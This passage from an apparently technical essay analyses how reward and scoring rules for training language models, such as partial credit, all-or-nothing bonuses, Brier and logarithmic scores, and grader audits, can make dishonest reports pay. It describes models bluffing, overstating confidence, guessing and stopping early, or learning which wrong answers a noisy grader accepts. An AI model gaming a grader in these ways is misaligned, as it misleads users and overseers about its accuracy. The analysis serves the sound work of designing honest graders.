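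All-or-nothing rewards sometimes failed too. Shang and colleagues report cases with one easy and one hard constraint in which the model quickly learned both with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. This may be because it almost never satisfied both at once. If each response has a 1% chance of complete success, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success, so every response in those groups scores zero. The starting probabilities therefore don't determine which reward is better. Verma advises adding partial credit when the reward stays at zero, then adding a correctness gate if the model exploits the partial credit.

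Here too, the benefit comes from finding right answers. A response either starts with a verb or doesn't, and a model that has learned both constraints does best under either reward. For a forecaster, though, the "half-right" answer may be the honest one. In the merger example, an all-or-nothing reward would train the model not to give its honest answer, "no, yes".

### Pooling rewards to make effort pay

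Economists give another reason to combine the scores for several questions. If an instructor can award only a limited number of points, splitting them among many questions may leave each one worth too little to justify the work.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in peer grading. A student reviews a classmate's homework against n criteria, such as whether a proof is missing its base case, and states the probability that the homework meets each one. The instructor compares these probabilities with the teaching staff's marks and gives a score between 0 and 1. A lazy student can skip the reading and report the class average for each criterion. The instructor therefore wants reading the homework to raise a student's expected score as much as possible.

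Suppose a student grades homework on ten criteria, each met by half of all submissions. For each criterion, reading the homework has an independent 0.1 probability of revealing whether it is met. The student's score on a criterion averages 1 if they know the answer and 0.5 if they don't. If the instructor averages the ten scores, reading raises the student's expected result by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Now suppose the instructor counts only the criterion with the highest expected score according to the student's own report. A student who reads has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of learning the truth about at least one criterion, which is enough for full marks. Reading is then worth 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.33, more than six times its value under the average. As the number of criteria n grows and the chance of learning each one shrinks to 1/n, the value of reading falls towards zero under the average but stays above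 0.3 under the best-criterion rule.

The rule provides this benefit without giving the student a reason to lie. The instructor can let her choose which criterion to count, and an honest student chooses the one she expects to do best on. A false report can't raise her expected score, whether she keeps that criterion or switches to another. But the rule is proper, not strictly proper, so some false reports score as well as the honest one. It ignores what she reports about the other nine criteria, and on the one she chose it checks only whether her report is above or below the class average. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper score makes honesty the only best report, with almost no loss of incentive.

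In peer grading, the student only decides whether to read, but in an exam with several topics she decides separately whether to study each one. A rule that counts only her best answer may lead her to stop studying after the first topic. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case. One of its rules gives full marks if the student answers at least a set number of questions and every answer she gives is right, and nothing otherwise.

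Paying only for complete success can encourage more effort. Suppose a test has three yes-or-no questions, each on a different topic, and a student will know an answer if she studies the topic but must guess if she doesn't. If each right answer earns a third of a point, studying a topic raises her expected score by a sixth of a point, so she studies only if she is willing to do the work for that gain (about 0.17 points). If she instead earns one point for three right answers and nothing otherwise, studying everything earns 1 for certain, while guessing everything earns 1/8 on average. Studying all three topics is now her best choice as long as she is willing to study each one for about 0.29 points.

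The rule also rewards bluffing. The table shows the student's expected score when full marks require three right answers:

| Answers she knows | Leaves the rest blank | Guesses the rest | Revised rule, leaves the rest blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column comes from a revised rule that Hartline and colleagues show to be equivalent. It gives a student who leaves blanks the score she could have expected from guessing, and still gives zero for any wrong answer. She then does as well by being honest as by bluffing, and her incentive to study is unchanged. So pooled rewards don't have to create the original rule's conflict between effort and honesty.

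The payments in the table are designed for a student who either knows an answer or has an even chance of guessing it correctly. If she were 60% sure of the third answer, guessing would earn 0.6 on average, and leaving it blank would earn 0.5. Hartline and colleagues prove that an instructor can convert such a rule into one that is proper for every possible belief without weakening the incentive to study.

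They also show that pooling is unnecessary when the student succeeds at many tasks that take little effort. Her total is then predictable, so a sum of separate scores with an upper and lower limit works well. If success is rare, a threshold works better. They prove only that the better of the two methods always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible result.

It is less clear how much of this applies to AI training. These models of grading assume that students prefer to avoid effort and that the instructor can't offer more points. For a language model in training, effort has no penalty unless the reward or a length limit imposes one, and GRPO usually rescales the rewards however many points are offered. The closest parallel is a language model with a limited number of words to divide between parts of a task.

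### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some developers try to speed up learning with partial credit without changing which behavior earns the most reward. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) take a list of intermediate results from a reference solution, ending with the final answer. The model earns a point whenever it reaches a new result on the list. If it reaches the final answer, it receives all the remaining points, even if it took a different route.

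Under this last rule, only a response that solves the problem can earn the highest possible total, n points for n results. If some policy always solves the problem, it earns n points every time, and any policy that sometimes fails earns less on average. The best policies are therefore the same as when only the final answer is rewarded.

Jiang and colleagues' rule gives the response marked (1, 1, 0, 1) two points, because the last answer might be a lucky guess. Fu and colleagues' rule would give it four, because a right final answer suggests that the missing step wasn't needed. Fu and colleagues' rule is fairer to a model that finds its own method, but it also gives more credit to one that guesses.

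The case for partial credit is strongest on long problems. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8 after completing the previous ones, only 1.2% of its attempts succeed. With 40 steps, about one attempt in 7,500 does. A reward for success alone then gives the model almost nothing to learn from, whereas 80% of its attempts complete at least one step. Fu and colleagues tested their method on synthetic mathematics problems of different lengths. The table shows the share of problems the model solved after the same amount of training:

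| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| A judge's rating of each segment's logic | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Points, added up over the whole response | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Points, credited to the segment that earned them | 65% | 42% | 19% |

This differs from the experiment with writing constraints, where partial credit could hold a model back, probably because the steps of a proof or calculation build on each other, so learning the first ten brings a model closer to the eleventh. Learning to start a sentence with a verb may not help a model satisfy an unrelated constraint. This explanation fits Shang and colleagues' finding that partial credit is less harmful when half-right answers resemble fully right ones.

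The guarantee depends on some policy always succeeding. Suppose a problem is worth 10 points and a model has two methods. A bold method solves the problem half the time and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 5 points. A cautious one always earns 8 points but never solves it. The model earns more on average with the cautious method, although a reward for the final answer alone would favour the bold one.

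An older technique, potential-based shaping, avoids this by taking back the partial credit if the attempt fails. The bold method then scores higher again, because the cautious one earns nothing in total. But a failed attempt that completed eight steps has the same total as one that completed none, so a training algorithm that uses only the total treats them the same. Fu and colleagues deliberately let failed attempts keep their points.

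They acknowledge that the length limit on responses can break the condition. If the limit is too short for a full solution, the best policy is to maximize partial progress. At intermediate lengths, they found that the model tended to guess the answer and stop early. On one set of very hard problems, a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens (word fragments) later did better at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a limit of 8,000. They think the shorter limit helped because complete solutions were out of reach, so the model had nothing to gain from guessing.

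Forecasts of uncertain events don't meet the condition, because no policy is always right about whether a merger will go through. Suppose the goal in the merger example is to get both answers right, and each right answer earns one point. A fully right response then earns the maximum of two points, as Fu and colleagues' method requires. But "no, yes" still has the highest expected score, while a reward for complete success alone favours "yes, yes". Unlike a good enough mathematics model, a forecaster can't satisfy both rewards with the same answer, however good it becomes. The developer therefore has to decide which question the model is answering before choosing how to give partial credit.

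## How can several parts be scored so that honesty pays?

A developer who knows what the model should report can usually find a grader that makes honest reporting the model's best strategy. The common method is to ask for probabilities and apply a proper score. But a proper score can still leave out something the user needs to know.

### A separate score for each part

The simplest repair is to drop the gate or the bonus, ask for a probability for each part, and add up the Brier scores. The developer can still give some parts more weight, for example by counting the merger forecast five times as much as the price forecast. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes that the sum stays proper if the weights are fixed in advance.

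Scoring each part separately doesn't reward the model for knowing how the parts depend on each other. Suppose one forecaster holds the beliefs in the merger table, and another gives the same probabilities for approval and a higher price but treats the two events as independent. Both report 0.45 and 0.69, so they get the same score whatever happens. Yet the first thinks there is a 42% chance that both events will happen, and the second thinks it is 31%. An investor who profits only if both happen would want to know which forecaster to trust. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, warn that a proper score isn't necessarily informative, and recommend comparing forecasts on several scores.

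Often the developer only needs to ask how likely it is that both events happen and add a third Brier score for that answer. The three answers (0.45, 0.69 and 0.42) then determine the whole table.

### One score for the whole combination

The model can also state a probability for each of the four combinations, and the grader can score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the combination that occurs. The forecaster who understands the dependence then averages −1.18, and the other forecaster averages −1.31.

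The logarithmic score also lets the grader take the parts one at a time, because

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B given A).

Let the model report x for approval, y for a higher price if regulators approve the merger, and z for a higher price if they block it. The grader always scores x. It then scores y or z, depending on what the regulators did. The expected score is

[0.45 log x + 0.55 log(1 − x)] + [0.42 log y + 0.03 log(1 − y)] + [0.27 log z + 0.28 log(1 − z)].

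Each bracket contains only one of the reports, so the model can maximize them separately. The best reports are x = 0.45, y = 0.42/0.45 = 0.933 and z = 0.27/0.55 = 0.491, which are all honest. Only one of the two price forecasts is scored, as under a gate, but the regulators' decision determines which one, and the model has already reported both. It therefore can't gain by predicting an unlikely merger to get an easier question. A developer who cares about the price only after an approval can leave out z, and the other two reports stay honest.

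Brier scores can be chained in the same way, but the order of the questions affects the total. If both events happen, an honest model's penalty is 0.31 when the merger question comes first and 0.25 when the price question comes first. Honest reporting is still the best strategy in either order. With the logarithmic score, the total is also the same in either order.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, found a related advantage of the logarithmic rule in prediction markets where each trader revises the current forecast and earns the change in its score. Only under this rule does a bet on the price given approval leave the market's probability of approval unchanged. Covering every combination of outcomes also doesn't cost the sponsor more money. If the opening forecast matches the beliefs in the merger example, the sponsor's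 greatest expected loss is 1.31 units for two separate markets and 1.18 for a joint one.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no questions need 1,023 probabilities and twenty need over a million, whether the model states them directly or branch by branch. Hanson notes that even updating such a forecast can be computationally intractable in the worst case. He suggests using conditional independence, since people often find it easier to say which events are related than to give exact probabilities. If each of ten events depends only on the one before it, 19 probabilities are enough.

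When training on questions with known answers, the developer can reduce the number of probabilities needed by revealing each answer before asking the next question. For example, the developer can ask for the probability of approval, tell the model what the regulators decided, and then ask about the price. Ten questions then need only ten probabilities per case, because the model doesn't have to describe the branches that didn't occur. Over many cases, it still practices each branch in proportion to how often that branch occurs. But a user who wants the full forecast before anything has happened must still ask about every branch that matters to her.

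The logarithmic score's infinite penalty is also a greater risk when there are many combinations. Setting a minimum probability prevents it, but slightly distorts the reported probability of any combination the model considers less likely than that minimum.

### Emphasis on some outcomes

Some developers care mostly about rare outcomes, such as floods. Suppose a model believes that a river will be low with probability 0.30, normal with 0.60, moderately flooded with 0.08 and severely flooded with 0.02. If the grader applies the logarithmic score only when there is a flood, the model does best by claiming that a flood is certain.

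One remedy is the conditional likelihood score. When a flood occurs, the grader divides each of the model's two flood probabilities by their sum, then scores the result. The model no longer gains by exaggerating the total probability of a flood, but the score also no longer measures whether that total is accurate. The censored likelihood score does measure this. It treats everything outside the region of interest as a single outcome, "no flood", and scores the probability of that outcome when no flood occurs.

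The table gives expected penalties for three reports. The alarmist report puts the chance of a flood at 55%, split between moderate and severe in the right proportion. The third report gives the honest probabilities for floods but swaps those for low and normal water.

| Score | Honest | Alarmist | Low and normal swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, floods only | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
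| Censored likelihood | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary logarithmic | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.16 |

Only the censored score penalizes the alarmist while ignoring the mistake the developer doesn't care about. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) showed that adding a strictly proper score for the yes-or-no forecast "will there be a flood?" to a conditional score makes the model's best report honest about every outcome in the region. If both scores are logarithmic, the sum is the censored likelihood. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) extended censoring to other strictly proper scores.

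In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, an "extremist" forecaster won on the largest 5% of observations. The censored score ranked the forecasters correctly, with average penalties of 0.16 for the perfect forecaster, 0.20 for the unconditional one and 2.21 for the extremist.

A developer may not need the emphasis at all. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that proper weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was worse. Holzmann and Klar reply that those simulations compared forecasts that were equally good outside the region of interest. Weighting helps when a forecast is good in that region and poor elsewhere. A model with limited capacity may produce such forecasts, but otherwise the ordinary logarithmic score seems the natural place to start.

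Censoring also repairs the biased training set described earlier, in which a developer in June uses only those questions about the coming December that already have answers. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the forecast at the same point as the data. Suppose the model gives an event a 20% chance of happening by June and a 35% chance by December. The grader should score the 20% on every question, including those where nothing has happened yet. This can't test the model's forecast for July to December. It also requires that the date when observation stops be independent of when the event happens, given what the forecaster knows. Any weights used in the scoring must not be derived from the forecast. In the paper's experiments, scores with such weights sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one.

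### Letting the grader find the best report

A more general repair, which Brehmer and Gneiting call properization, works for almost any improper score. The model states its belief, and the grader works out which report would have the best expected score under that belief, then scores that report instead. The model has no reason to misstate its belief, because doing so could only lead the grader to choose a worse report.

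In the merger example with the one-point bonus, the model states its four probabilities, and the grader enters "yes, yes" on its behalf. The developer gets the honest probabilities and can still reward complete success.

The method guarantees a proper score but not a strictly proper one. A model scores just as well by reporting any other belief that leads the grader to enter "yes, yes". Properizing the absolute error produces the zero-one score, which depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast is on. The properized score is strictly proper if different beliefs always have different best reports. Under cubed error, for example, a model that believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.604, and no other belief leads to that report. When different beliefs share a best report, the developer can add a small strictly proper score to the properized one.

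Sometimes there is no best report to substitute. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a squared error divided by the variance that the forecaster states, where stating a larger variance always lowers the expected penalty. With many parts, a best report may exist but take too long to compute.

### Scoring one part at random

Experimental economists often ask people to do several tasks and then pay for one chosen at random. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that this is essentially the only method that keeps choices honest if one assumes only that people never choose a dominated gamble (one clearly worse than another on offer). Paying for every task can lead people to hedge by making choices in one task that insure them against losses in another.

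A model trained to maximize expected reward doesn't need this protection. If the grader scores only one of two parts, chosen with equal probability, the expected reward is half the sum of the two scores, so the best report is the same as when the grader scores both. The developer then has to check only one part, which matters when checking requires an expert, but the reward is noisier. With an algorithm such as GRPO, drawing the same part for every response in a group avoids comparing one response's easy part with another's hard part.

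The draw that decides which part counts must not depend on the answers. If the grader tends to pick whichever part is easiest to verify, the model can influence the choice through its answers, which brings back the problems of gated credit.

Scoring one part at random also fails when one part is about the answer to another. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The grader scores the answer a quarter of the time and the model's stated confidence in it, using 1 minus the Brier score, the rest of the time. Choosing the most likely option and honestly reporting 0.4 confidence scores 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.67 on average. Choosing the impossible option and reporting zero confidence scores 0.75.

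Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, studied when a payment can draw out an honest belief about a person's own choice without changing the choice. For a single question with one right answer, it can. Their method draws a number z between 0 and 1. If the stated confidence is at least z, the person wins a prize if the answer is right. Otherwise, she wins it with probability z. If her answer is right with probability p and she states q, her chance of winning is

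½ × [1 + p² − (q − p)²].

The last two terms are the expected reward under RLCR, so RLCR creates the same incentives without the lottery. It is one of the rewards that satisfy Tan and colleagues' conditions.

When a test has several questions and rewards each right answer, however, Pęski and Stewart prove that no reward can elicit the probability of scoring above a cut-off without distorting some answers. This includes the probability that all the answers are right. In the merger example, "no, yes" has the higher expected score when each answer is scored separately, but "yes, yes" is more likely to be entirely right. A smaller reward for confidence changes the answers for a narrower range of beliefs, but it can always tip some near-ties.

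The developer can avoid this by asking how many answers the model expects to get right (1.24 for "no, yes"), which the theorem allows. She can also ask about events that don't depend on the model's answers, such as "How likely is it that regulators approve the merger and the price rises?" If neither is possible, she can reward the self-report separately, as in OpenAI's confessions.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

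A model can't weigh the risk of an error without knowing the penalty for it, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. For an answer with several parts, the prompt should also state which parts count and whether there is a bonus. But stating the rule can at most lead the model to give the report that scores best under it, so announcing an all-or-nothing bonus encourages the model to bluff.

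Telling a model that honesty maximizes its expected score may work better than showing it the scoring formula. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment in which people reported more accurate beliefs when told that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when shown how the payment worked. A developer can truthfully tell a model this only if the grader is proper, and the approach is untested on language models.

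Training a single model on stated penalties had seemed to fail. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses to a question are wrong and the other six abstain, each wrong answer gets −1.73 after the division and each abstention gets +0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 0.11 points or 9. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

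They removed the division. Because a penalty of 9 then dominated the training, they also multiplied all the rewards for a given threshold by the same factor, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So a single model can learn to adjust to the stated threshold, although its accuracy at the highest threshold was below the 90% requested.

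Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked models whether their own answers were true, used labelled examples to convert the result into a probability, and withheld answers whose probability fell below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can never produce more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it scored better than a format that let the models choose whether to abstain. But when he fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it scored worse than that format at a threshold of 0.75.

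### What a proper score can't correct

A model scored on its stated confidence learns to predict the grader's verdict, including the grader's errors. If the grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers right, a model that gives its answer a 90% chance of being right does best by stating 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. One that gives its answer no chance of being right does best by stating 20%. Brehmer and Gneiting suggest adjusting the forecast for the noise before scoring it. Here the grader would convert a stated 90% into 87.5%, which makes 90% the best report again. This requires known error rates that the model can't influence. A model that learns which wrong answers the grader accepts will state high confidence in them.

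If a second reward, perhaps for pleasing users, adds 0.1 points times the stated confidence to a negative Brier score, a model earns the most on average by overstating its confidence by 5 percentage points. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) offers people an extra choice between two lotteries, which reveals whether outside stakes are biasing their reports and in which direction. A developer can inspect the other rewards directly, and should add them to the score before checking whether honest reports maximize the expected total.

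All the scaling factors that He and colleagues considered have the same best policy, but training gets closer to it with some than with others. Shrinking the large penalties from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, and leaving them large risked unstable training. He and colleagues therefore began with the full penalties and reduced them gradually.

### How to audit a grader

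These distortions are hard to see in a grader's formula but easy to find by calculation. A developer can check a grader before training anything:

1. Write down the belief that each part is supposed to state, and the full reward, including penalties for bad formatting and any rewards from other sources.
2. List the possible reports. Include abstentions, unreadable output, lists, and answers the model knows are wrong.
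3. Choose a range of beliefs. Include cases where the parts depend on each other, where two answers are almost equally likely, and where the model has little chance of being right.
4. For each belief, compute the expected score of every report and find the best one.
5. Compare it with the honest report. Record how far apart they are and how much the model gains by switching. If a false report ties with the honest one, the score is proper at that belief but doesn't enforce honesty.

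The choice of beliefs matters most. Take the merger grader with the one-point bonus, and keep the probabilities of approval and a higher price at 0.45 and 0.69. The table varies only the probability that both happen:

| Probability of both | Honest answer, "no, yes" | "Yes, yes" | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (the minimum) | 1.79 | 1.28 | none |
| 0.31 (independent) | 1.62 | 1.45 | none |
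| 0.39 | 1.54 | 1.53 | none |
| 0.42 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 (the maximum) | 1.48 | 1.59 | 0.11 |

This grader would have passed an audit based on the assumption that events are independent. The Brier-2 reward also looks fine unless the audit includes questions that the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly.

When there are too many possible reports to list, the developer can simulate forecasters whose quality is known, as Lerch and colleagues did. One forecaster reports the true probabilities, and the others exaggerate, hedge or fail on purpose. If any of them reliably scores higher on average than the honest one, the grader needs to be fixed. The developer should also apply the training algorithm's rescaling to the simulated scores, because GRPO's division can make a score favor dishonest reports even if it passes every other check.

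After training, the developer can look for answers that no fixed belief could justify. Moon proposes checking that a model that declines a question at one stated threshold never answers it at a higher one. He also recommends reporting which questions the model answers and how often it abstains, because a model can pass the first check by abstaining on everything.
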